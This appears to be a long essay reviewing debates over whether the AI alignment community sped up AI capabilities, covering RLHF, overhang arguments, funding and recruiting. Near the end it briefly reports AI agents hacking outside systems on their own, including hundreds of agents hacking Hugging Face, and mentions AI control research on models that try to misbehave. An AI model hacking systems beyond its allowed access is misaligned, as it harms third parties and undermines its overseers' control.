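If a researcher declines a job offer from a frontier company, its safety team might be one person short at a critical moment, or somebody more careless might take the job. If the researcher accepts, their work might mostly help the company sell a more capable model. The researcher can't test which of these is most likely before the offer expires. A high salary, clever colleagues and the chance to matter all make it tempting to believe the first two, which favour accepting. Ngo adds the fear of not fulfilling one's potential, and admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

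A calculation with invented figures shows how this can mislead someone who never lies. Suppose an action does 1 unit of harm, and each story about it gives an estimate that misses the truth by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1. A story picked at random gives the correct value of −1 on average. But if the person thinks of ten stories and believes the most favourable, the estimate averages about +0.5, and a harmful action looks helpful. With twenty stories it averages about +0.9. With two, the action would usually still look harmful, so people who think of more stories are easier to mislead. Averaging all ten stories would give the right sign almost every time, as long as the stories don't all share the same mistake.

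In most jobs, experience corrects this kind of error. A shopkeeper who overestimates demand has unsold stock within weeks. Somebody who joins an AI company to reduce harm may wait decades to learn whether AI went well, and will never learn what would have happened if they hadn't joined. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, pointed out another bias. The effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so people who look back on their careers tend to overrate action, especially action that gave them more power.

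### When "someone else will do it"

Many of the convenient stories rely on marginal reasoning, judging an action by the difference it makes if everyone else's choices stay the same. This works well when the person acting is one of very many. For example, a reader of Ngo's retrospective asked whether avoiding the community's mistakes would mean refusing to use ChatGPT, and thought it wouldn't. Marginal reasoning supports this answer, since one subscription hardly affects what OpenAI does.

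Treating other people's progress as fixed works much less well when only a few people are involved. In 2018 and 2019 hardly anyone at DeepMind was working on language models, because its leaders thought an AI needed something like a body, or at least a simulated world, to learn. Ngo says this changed when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and began work with a colleague on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Anyone at OpenAI who had judged their own work by assuming DeepMind's progress was fixed would have been wrong, because that progress depended partly on where one of their colleagues chose to work.

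People can also go wrong by copying a choice without knowing the reasons for it. One commenter gave the example of AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to misbehave. The nonprofit Redwood Research took it up for reasons that depended on its own skills and the situation at the time. Junior researchers then took up the subject without knowing those reasons, partly because they were expected to start building things on the third day of their grants or training programmes. The commenter thought many of them "kinda wasted their time". Redwood could still have been right to work on it.

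The error is largest when several people each expect the others to go ahead. Suppose three companies could release the first popular chatbot. If one holds back, the release comes a month later. If two hold back, it comes six months later, and if all three do, it comes three years later. Each company assumes the other two will go ahead, so it expects to delay the release by only a month and decides that this isn't worth the sacrifice. Their separate estimates add up to three months, although holding back together would have delayed the release by three years.

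Ngo thinks something like this happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He doesn't clearly remember how the team justified the release, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely candidate was another group of researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and were reasoning the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT but didn't release it for fear of speeding up the race. One commenter thought this might have been among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, but not clearly a good one, since OpenAI went ahead anyway and won the public and the political influence that Anthropic might have had.

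Another commenter called the usual mistake "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but assume that the bad effects would have happened anyway. Someone replied that holding back has bad effects too, because even a laboratory that refused to race would have to keep up with the best models to have much influence on safety. That may be true, but people still need to count the bad effects of keeping up.

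Critics of marginal reasoning can overlook that other people can check it. One reader argued that this is why a person who fears self-deception should prefer standard methods, such as those of textbook economics. Relying on principles alone is no safer, because a person who has promised to be honest can still decide that honesty only means never lying, or that it means volunteering every important fact, depending on which is convenient that day.

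### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for when people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and as a result become a significant force in making it happen faster and go further.

His main example is an email that Sam Altman, then head of the startup funder Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. In the version in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and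 whose staff would receive startup-like pay. OpenAI was founded later that year.

Altman's first claim, that nobody can stop AI from ever being developed, could be true without supporting his second. Even if AI is inevitable in the long run, what people do still affects when it arrives and how many companies race to build it. Altman compared Google getting there first with someone better getting there first. He left out the possibility that a second project would make Google hurry.

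People can also overcorrect by dismissing the argument that "it will happen anyway". The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that huge language models, and the race to build them, could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo thinks she underrates how much steadily cheaper computing would have contributed to both without OpenAI. So the argument was partly right. Anyone who relies on it should be able to say who else would do the same work, and how much later.

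### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that could turn into very rapid progress once a constraint is removed. The usual example is computing hardware. If companies train their models on a thousandth of the hardware they could afford, and then discover how valuable the models are, they can quickly scale up a thousandfold, and capabilities may jump before anyone has adapted. Some alignment researchers concluded that faster progress now would be safer, because it would use up the easy gains early and progress would then be slower during the dangerous period.

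Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on training models with human feedback, made this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought that if researchers avoided a useful technique, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be more abrupt when they realized what it could do. He would also rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that has already spent $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

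One commenter on Ngo's post gave a careful version of the claim. Nobody doubted that capabilities work would make powerful AI arrive sooner, but the hope was that progress would be slower at any given level of capability, giving people more months to work with models that were close to dangerous but not yet dangerous.

In an invented example of this trade, an early start makes AI nearly dangerous after six years and dangerous after nine. With a late start, AI becomes nearly dangerous after nine years and dangerous after ten. The late start gives three more years of early research but two fewer years with nearly dangerous models, so it is better only if a year of early research is worth more than two-thirds of a year with those models. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when systems are close to posing a risk, because only then can researchers study the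 serious failures directly. On that view, the early start is clearly better. Someone who works on agent foundations and doesn't need the models could reasonably choose the late start.

Ngo objects to how people used the idea of a bottleneck, though he doesn't deny that one could work this way. In the simplest model of progress, things take time, so earlier work allows more work later. Christiano's own well-known argument, that AI will speed up its own development gradually, also suggests that early progress will compound. To get round this, people picked the part of AI progress they wanted to accelerate and assumed something else would hold the rest back. Different people in the field found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, to help AI researchers get American visas, and to consider starting a European AI project. Ngo calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps",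 in which the limiting factor is whatever no safety person has decided to work on yet.

Hardware was the best candidate for a real limit, because chip factories take years to build. But investment has poured into chips and data centres. Several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, also take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If that happens, Ngo argues, using up the spare hardware early will have brought the dangerous period closer without slowing later progress as promised. Ngo doesn't expect it to happen, but he objects that the same people accept both this idea and the argument for using up spare hardware early.

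They can be partly reconciled. One commenter replied that even a software-only process will run more slowly on fewer chips, so an early start still helps. Another answered that the fastest improvement now seems likely to come when hardware is growing most steeply, which would make trying to use up the overhang about as badly timed as it could be. Marks, who defended much of the work Ngo criticised, agreed that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

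The commenter who gave the careful version also named its weak point: impressive demonstrations attract more money for hardware. An early push uses up spare hardware only if it doesn't cause companies to build much more of it. ChatGPT was such a demonstration, and it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

Altman gave Ngo the overhang argument in person in 2022 or 2023, saying that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger from spare computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power Altman had said worried him. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Looking back, Ngo thinks he had been "flinching away" from that thought. Employees who depend on a leader's approval have a reason not to test the leader's arguments too hard, whether or not they speak up in public.

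### The dispute over human feedback

The overhang argument was only one of the reasons for the most disputed piece of alignment research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano began full-time work on training models from human judgements at OpenAI in 2017. He didn't expect it to solve alignment, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good, and a model might behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave. He saw it as a first step towards harder methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. Those methods also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning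 researchers he talked to at the time thought was impractical. The first results on language models came in 2019. A follow-up was polished enough for commercial use, and some of the team went on to put it into OpenAI's products.

Ngo argues that this work soon lost its connection with the theory behind it and became very similar to what a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable models would have done. Safety arguments of this kind then helped all three leading companies:

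- At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger language models partly because they would allow better alignment research. Other researchers joined WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, on the theory that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
- At DeepMind, some people argued that language models were a safer path than the company's usual reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Irving's team then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot, Sparrow, which became important for Google's later Gemini models.
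- At Anthropic, the first published paper described the making of a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo points out that the company was creating the assistant in order to have something to align.

Ngo thinks the DeepMind argument was probably insincere, because people who feared reinforcement learning should not have pioneered a new use of it. But the people who feared it may not have been the ones who added it, so this is better evidence about the group than about any one person in it. Some insiders also rejected the stories when they heard them. One OpenAI researcher remembered arguing at the time that the honesty case for WebGPT was obviously weak, and worked on something else.

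Christiano's defence is that RLHF made little difference to the speed of AI progress. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, and others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He compared holding back useful techniques to delay AI with opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. In a footnote he later added a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also rejected any vague assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

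Oliver Habryka replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. In his view, RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the earlier model it grew out of. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. The only other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF process by then was Anthropic, and some of its staff came from OpenAI. He also remembered supporters of the work telling him that it might well not get done without them. If so, they could not easily claim later that its commercial effects were inevitable.

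Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do RLHF eventually, and that the benefit of doing it sooner was that researchers could move on to the next thing. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was conversational and easy to access, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed that training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the models' progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

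Later in the exchange, Christiano said he would probably accept the $10 billion figure, out of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this increase of 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. So he and Habryka could nearly agree on the amount of money and still disagree about how much it mattered. Christiano made his estimate before most of the spending that followed ChatGPT, and it would be too low if early investment led to later investment.

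Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained with human feedback. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When Ngo quotes this sentence, he inserts a note that the larger model had learned to imitate good answers. The note matters because, if the larger model was plain GPT-3, the comparison shows that extra training helped but not that human feedback was better than imitation.

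Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, argued that the small model had been trained to please OpenAI's raters, so it had probably learned their particular tastes as well as what makes an answer good. Ngo at first thought this made little difference to his point, but when a reader pressed him, he accepted that correcting for it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He added that he was not confident about what would have happened without RLHF, and that he was suspicious because Christiano had not discussed such a striking result from his own team's work.

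Some people with less reason to defend Christiano thought RLHF mattered commercially. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that something as easy as reinforcement learning would work, but said after Sparrow that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". That supports Habryka's view that the technique was important, but it doesn't show how long the industry would have taken to find it. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. But Schulman had co-written an early AI safety paper, so he was not far outside the alignment community.

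The benefits are as uncertain as the drawbacks. Marks thought RLHF was the right place to start, because researchers who tested debate without first studying simple human feedback couldn't tell whether the debate itself was helping. Raemon argued that companies will fix visible problems anyway once they affect sales, so safety researchers gain more by working early on problems that companies ignore. Christiano himself said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3. If the next steps had to wait for stronger models, much of the head start was lost.

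Hindsight may also make the decision look worse than it was. Yudkowsky, a critic of this style of research, had praised the 2020 follow-up because the team noticed that their method would break down if pushed too far and measured where that happened. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo moved somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

### Other explanations

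Ngo argues that incentives distorted people's reasoning. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. People who sincerely tried to advance both would then have made more progress on capabilities.

Safety work and capabilities work are also hard to separate. *Safetywashing*, a study that one commenter had helped with, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it covered were highly correlated with general capabilities. These included benchmarks of how well models match human preferences. A researcher could raise scores on such a benchmark and sincerely call it safety work, while mostly making the model more capable.

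Wei Dai thinks Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy in general. His evidence is MIRI's early plan for a self-improving AI, which might have had only one philosopher working on it. MIRI had little money or prestige to protect, so corruption by power is a poor explanation of the plan. Ngo found this too close to a sceptical argument that could apply to anything. Wei Dai answered that the same scepticism had led him to criticise MIRI's plans when most of the community supported them, and to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

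Other readers pointed to differences in belief. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making them more capable, even without a hidden motive. Another commenter thought Ngo had missed one of the biggest psychological factors, enthusiasm for AI. According to this commenter, many safety researchers had loved the idea of AI before they came to fear it, and reacted to new abilities with more delight than alarm.

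Some readers doubted that things had gone badly at all. One argued that without safety-minded people in the industry, Google, Facebook and the universities would still have advanced AI, and fewer leaders of AI companies would talk publicly about the danger. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* gives some figures that fit this view. On a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and xAI's equalled OpenAI's o3 a year later. But OpenAI had already shown that such models could attract huge numbers of users and a great deal of investment, so the speed with which both companies caught up is little evidence of when they would have started on their own. One commenter who thought the community's effect was modest still estimated that it could have sped up AI development by as much as two to four years.

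Whether the community pessimized its goal of advancing alignment faster than capabilities therefore depends on the comparison. One commenter argued that the natural comparison is with a world where the community never existed, and that alignment is probably further ahead now than it would have been in that world at the same level of capability. Another preferred to compare it with a community that had the same aim but stayed out of capabilities work, and thought the real one had plausibly done worse. Ngo's charge is much stronger on the second comparison, but that comparison requires that the people who went into capabilities work would have been willing to do something else.

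### Can people resist the incentives?

In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit argued that the human mind doesn't keep desires and beliefs clearly apart. People who are paid well for work that could help to kill everyone are unlikely to see it that way, because their beliefs usually shift until the job seems harmless or even helpful. Kulveit called this an "epistemic distortion field" and said that intelligence doesn't protect against it, since clever people just produce cleverer justifications. On this view, a whole field can go wrong with hardly anyone lying, and asking people about their motives won't reveal much.

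John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, granted that this described most people but thought Kulveit's account lacked the proper mood. Wentworth could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but he wanted to stay alive far more than he wanted a few million dollars. He argued that refusing is the obvious answer for someone who keeps that in mind. Careful thought may occasionally show that the obvious answer is wrong, but a person who starts weighing the offer without feeling any pull to refuse is probably looking for an excuse to accept. Wentworth said he makes a habit of noticing when mainstream status attracts him and telling himself "IT'S A TRAP!", because people who chase it mostly end up conforming, with less power than they expected.

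Kulveit believed that Wentworth and perhaps some tens of other people he knew could do this. For most people, he thought, repeatedly overruling their own wishes in the name of preventing doom was unhealthy and bad for original research, and it would be better to change the incentives. Another commenter found this puzzling, and argued that turning down a job at an AI company can't be so great a strain, because nearly everyone on Earth manages not to work at one.

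The commenter is right about people who have never wanted the job. The difficulty is greater for those who have already organised their lives around AI. Their friends work at the companies, and they would have to give up their best chance of influencing something they think may decide the future. Critics of the companies have incentives too. One reader told Ngo that his contrarian posts had probably won him more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo had said that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

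## Did recruiting for alignment help or backfire?

Most of the people who faced these incentives had come to AI because somebody persuaded them it mattered. The alignment community spent much of the 2010s trying to persuade people of this, and the first people it courted publicly were rich and famous.

### Wealthy and prominent people

The argument for recruiting people who had built impressive companies was that they were probably competent, and that competent people with money would make good allies. Ngo, who wasn't closely involved at the time, thinks the idea was plausible but doesn't know how explicitly anyone reasoned this way.

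DeepMind was an early beneficiary. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel hosted with MIRI. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that the endorsement meant a lot because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and this was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, then invested, although Mallaby credits Thiel's partner Luke Nosek with pushing the deal through. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

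This was only partly an effort to recruit for alignment. Yudkowsky had by then turned from hastening superintelligence to making it safe, but one commenter on Ngo's retrospective recalled that MIRI as a whole had not. Legg was an early commenter on LessWrong and needed little persuading about the danger. Yudkowsky was helping people who shared some of his worries and wanted to build AGI anyway. It is unclear whether they would have found another investor a year later.

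*Superintelligence*, published in 2014, was a more deliberate bid for attention. In it, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people could be impossible to control. The book became a bestseller, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on its cover. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was bringing well-known people to its conferences, including Elon Musk. Some of this went as the organisers hoped. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the institute funded 37 research projects that year.

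Musk and Altman also founded OpenAI that year, promising to share its technology with everyone. Ngo considers this close to the opposite of what the early community wanted, since openness gives more people access to dangerous technology. In 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. OpenAI also gave DeepMind a rival. Court documents from Musk's lawsuit include a 2017 exchange in which Greg Brockman, another founder, predicted that they would soon look back on the days when the "enemy was just DM".

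Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the third company, Anthropic, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long supported the alignment community, led its first round of investment.

Ngo used to attribute the founding of OpenAI to Silicon Valley's habit of acting quickly, but now considers that "absurdly charitable" and blames a bias towards gaining power. A commenter went further and argued that Altman's email to Musk was an attempt to advance himself, not a mistaken attempt to prevent a bad outcome. If that is right, a clearer explanation of the risk would have changed nothing, because Altman already understood it well enough to use it. Another commenter thought Altman and other AI leaders had benefited from the alignment community in their recruiting, their funding and the story they told about themselves.

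Ngo contrasts all this with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry studies magic the way a scientist would. Fan fiction carries very little prestige for a researcher. Ngo thinks the story was much more successful at attracting people who could think clearly about alignment, presumably because people don't read fan fiction to advance their careers.

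No one has counted how many researchers the fan fiction brought in, but it sometimes worked together with the more prestigious approach, the book *Superintelligence*. One doctoral student found the story by chance, went on to read Yudkowsky's essays and accepted that alignment was a serious problem. The student concluded that it was "basically The Problem" and started looking for ways to recruit others only after finishing *Superintelligence*.

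### Grants as recruitment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and was not convinced. He thought advanced AI might be more like a tool than an agent with aims of its own. He later recalled that MIRI's lack of endorsements from relevant experts had seemed "the most important data point about it". He changed his mind after prominent people, including some machine learning researchers, took *Superintelligence* seriously, and his foundation then began to make grants.

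| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | about $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | about $5.6 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | University groups | almost $10 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |

Ngo thinks these amounts reflect conventional prestige. MIRI had laid out the case for worrying about AI, yet it received less than a tenth of the foundation's AI safety money in 2017. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the grants, explained that year that MIRI's approach, agent foundations, had little support among AI researchers and so wouldn't attract many new people. The foundation was choosing research partly by whether it would appeal to future recruits. Ngo distrusts this kind of backward reasoning, and here it let people who didn't yet take the danger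 seriously influence what alignment research would be.

Giving MIRI more money would not necessarily have been a better use of it. Wei Dai pointed out that in 2016 a larger grant could have paid for MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. An early contributor to agent foundations described the work as an "extremely fun" field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI more later, granting it $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Still, a funder who had been wrong for eight years while trusting prestigious people had some reason to trust them less afterwards, and Ngo is right that the early grants don't show this change.

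Ngo criticises the OpenAI grant most. The foundation's $30 million was 3% of the billion dollars that donors pledged when the company launched. But according to TechCrunch, OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, which makes the foundation's share nearly 23%. Ngo presents this as a case of jumping down the slippery slope, because people who thought they were adding a little to something inevitable turned out to be among its main supporters.

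The percentage overstates how much the money mattered, since Microsoft alone invested $1 billion in 2019. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. The grant put Karnofsky on the board, where he stayed until 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, joined the board that year. These seats carried real influence, but it failed the one time its holders used it against the company's leader. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

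The grant also helped OpenAI recruit. Ngo argues that the company's authority on alignment depended on who chose to associate with it, and that without those people the rest of the field could have rejected its approach more easily. The foundation disclosed at the time that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective blamed the reliance on a single large funder. Someone replied that the funder's own strong agenda, which conflicted with that of the field's founders, mattered more.

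### Machine learning researchers and students

Until recently, most machine learning researchers wanted nothing to do with alignment. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in the field, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most researchers he met there thought the company's mission of building AGI was eccentric. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that academics thought the people worried about extinction were "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

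Alignment researchers tried to overcome this by presenting their concerns as ordinary research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Christiano and others, 2016) described failures that researchers could study in simple systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. The same year, Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AGI, built from known techniques with no new insight into intelligence. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes the resulting approach as more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety today, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

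The case for large-scale recruiting rested on how small the field was. A 2022 proposal assumed that 49 hours went into other AI research for every hour spent on safety, so if every researcher moved just 2% of their time to alignment, the time spent on it would double. The proposal also considered what would happen if solving alignment made training 10% more expensive. Researchers who had never taken safety seriously might not bother to use the solution, so somebody would have to win them over sooner or later. Many people could also work at once on some of the research, such as finding out what individual parts of a neural network do, which took patience more than genius.

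One reader replied that persuading the whole industry would only delay the danger, because computing would keep getting cheaper until a hobbyist could build a dangerous AI at home. Another said that doctoral students with no paper at a major conference by their second or third year may have to defend their place in the programme. They need topics that can go from nothing to a paper in under a year, and the commenter thought AI safety had hardly any. A third doubted that frightening people would work, and suggested telling them only that long-term risks deserve more study. Many could agree with that, though few would change careers over it.

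A mathematician at the University of Melbourne favoured "aggressively" recruiting colleagues who published at the big AI conferences, because they were already doing capabilities research and some alignment work would be better than none. The mathematician expected them to take up alignment if it interested them or promised status, not because they were worried, and to drift towards work that helps capabilities as much as safety. The mathematician also thought that if many of them joined, the community's informal rules about what not to publish would become much weaker.

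The third post in Ngo's retrospective, "Conforming to the ML Community", is about the downside of this outreach. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, treats machine learning and alignment as having different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts. For example, a machine learning researcher may ask whether a change in training improves a model's score, while an alignment researcher asks whether the model has acquired goals of its own that the score doesn't reveal. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo, who accuses alignment researchers of giving up clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology".

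Academic publishing encourages this. Each paper has to support one modest claim on its own, which favours questions that researchers can settle quickly. Reinforcement learning theorists, for instance, worked for years mostly on toy problems small enough to write out in a table, because they could prove things about them. This system doesn't suit ideas that take five years to become precise, and Ngo thinks alignment depends on such ideas.

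But standards that exclude some good ideas also exclude bad ones. *Publish or perish* urges alignment researchers to make their work publishable. In the discussion of it, one contributor granted that people put too much effort into papers, but warned that it is very easy to think you are making "actual progress" when reviewers would quickly find the work half-finished or a repeat of something you hadn't read.

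Some in the community worried that if the rewards in money and prestige grew too large, the field would fill with applicants who had learned to sound right, and funders would no longer be able to tell who was good. One optimist answered that people have always got useful work from others by paying them, and that alignment research is easier to check than a builder's work on a house. That seems too hopeful, because a homeowner finds out about a leaking roof when it rains, while researchers still disagree about whether human-feedback training helped.

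### How many people, and where they went

Estimates of the field's size are rough. One from early 2023 was about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, compared with 100,000 or more people doing machine learning research. OpenAI then had about 400 staff, about seven of whom worked on aligning systems smarter than people. By 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tallies the staff of safety organisations, estimated that there were about 600 technical workers and 500 people in governance and other non-technical roles.

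Such tallies tend to miss academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* agreed that the part of the field linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) was small even compared with a single academic subfield. They were less sure that much of the academic work would matter for aligning AGI.

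MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months, had trained more than 500 researchers by 2026. It surveyed its early participants in 2024, and 72 replied. Of those, about 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, in a job or independently, and one reported working on capabilities. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached several thousand people, but they are short and mostly online, and completing one is weak evidence of what someone does next.

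The MATS result is good news for recruiters, but it doesn't settle whether recruiting helped alignment. Graduates who had left the field had less reason to answer the survey, so the 78% figure may be too high. The survey also relied on people's own descriptions of their work, so someone who does safety research at Anthropic counts toward the 78% even if that research helps the company build a more capable model. Many MATS mentors work at frontier companies, so newcomers often learn the subject from people whose employers are competing to build more capable models.

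### A break-even for recruiting

Suppose a campaign brings 100 people into AI, of whom 70 do safety work and 30 speed up capabilities. If each of the 30 undoes the work of k safety researchers, the campaign's net effect is the work of 70 − 30k safety researchers. Recruiting does net harm when k is above 70/30, or about 2.3.

The result changes a good deal depending on what the recruits would have done without the campaign. If half of the 70 would have gone into safety work anyway, the campaign added only 35 people to safety. If 20 of the 30 would have worked on capabilities anyway, it added only ten people to capabilities.

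| Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Recruiting does net harm if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 10 | 7 |
| 35 | 10 | 3.5 |

People who arrive through the alignment community often go to places like OpenAI. Thirty extra people there would have increased its staff by 7.5%. A supporter of recruiting can argue that k must be tiny because, using the 2023 estimates, 30 newcomers would have added only 0.03% to machine learning research as a whole, while 70 would have enlarged technical safety research by 23%. But the 0.03% is a share of 100,000 researchers, most of whom had nothing to do with the most advanced models.

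Nobody has measured k, partly because it has no natural unit. Someone would have to decide how many months of alignment research make up for speeding up capabilities by a month, and Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how much a single technique had sped things up. Recruits are also hard to classify, because the same person can contribute to capabilities at one time and safety at another. *What just happened?* names Jacob Hilton and William Saunders among the alignment-minded researchers who worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In 2024 both signed an open letter demanding that AI companies let staff warn the public about risks, and Saunders testified to the US Senate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, worked on alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed him in 2024, then founded an investment fund, Situational Awareness, which has put $400 million into overcoming a bottleneck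 in chip production.

An average would also hide the few people who matter most. If one recruit in 500 started something that undid the work of 1,000 safety researchers, while each of the others did one researcher's worth of good, recruiting would do about twice as much harm as good. Yet a survey of 72 randomly chosen recruits would miss the harmful one 87% of the time, and its results would suggest that nearly everybody was doing fine. A survey could just as easily miss a rare recruit who made a breakthrough in alignment, and so understate the benefit. Even following up most graduates of a programme could therefore leave its total effect unknown.

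Even with complete records, recruiters would struggle to find out whether their work helped or backfired, because they can't rerun the same decade without their programmes and they depend on funders who want to see good results. Organisers could at least learn how many people enter safety or capabilities work because of a programme. To do this, they could choose at random among applicants near the cut-off, then follow those they admitted and those they rejected for ten years.

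### What recruiting has gained

Much of the safety research that now exists would probably not have happened without recruiting for alignment. Ten years ago there was little commercial demand for studying whether an AI system might deceive its makers. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective thought that technical safety had become "surprisingly good" in the past two or three years, and that events had vindicated Amodei's and Christiano's approach. Ngo found this bizarre given the recent incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems on their own.

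When asked for examples of real progress, the commenter mentioned singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, along with other mostly theoretical work. Ngo replied that none of it needed hands-on work with large language models, and that it had received far less talent and money than the approach it was supposed to justify. This is a fair criticism of how the field used its recruits, but not of recruiting itself, because theoretical work needs recruits too.

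Recruiting also put people inside the companies who could later say what they had seen. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he thought Anthropic had avoided an equally serious incident partly by luck. This claim carried more weight coming from him than it would have from someone who had never worked there.

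The most prominent warning of that year came from Jacob Coxon, who had not worked on safety. In his resignation statement, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Until he resigned, he would have counted among the 30 in the break-even sum. Earlier departures had produced similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time key staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

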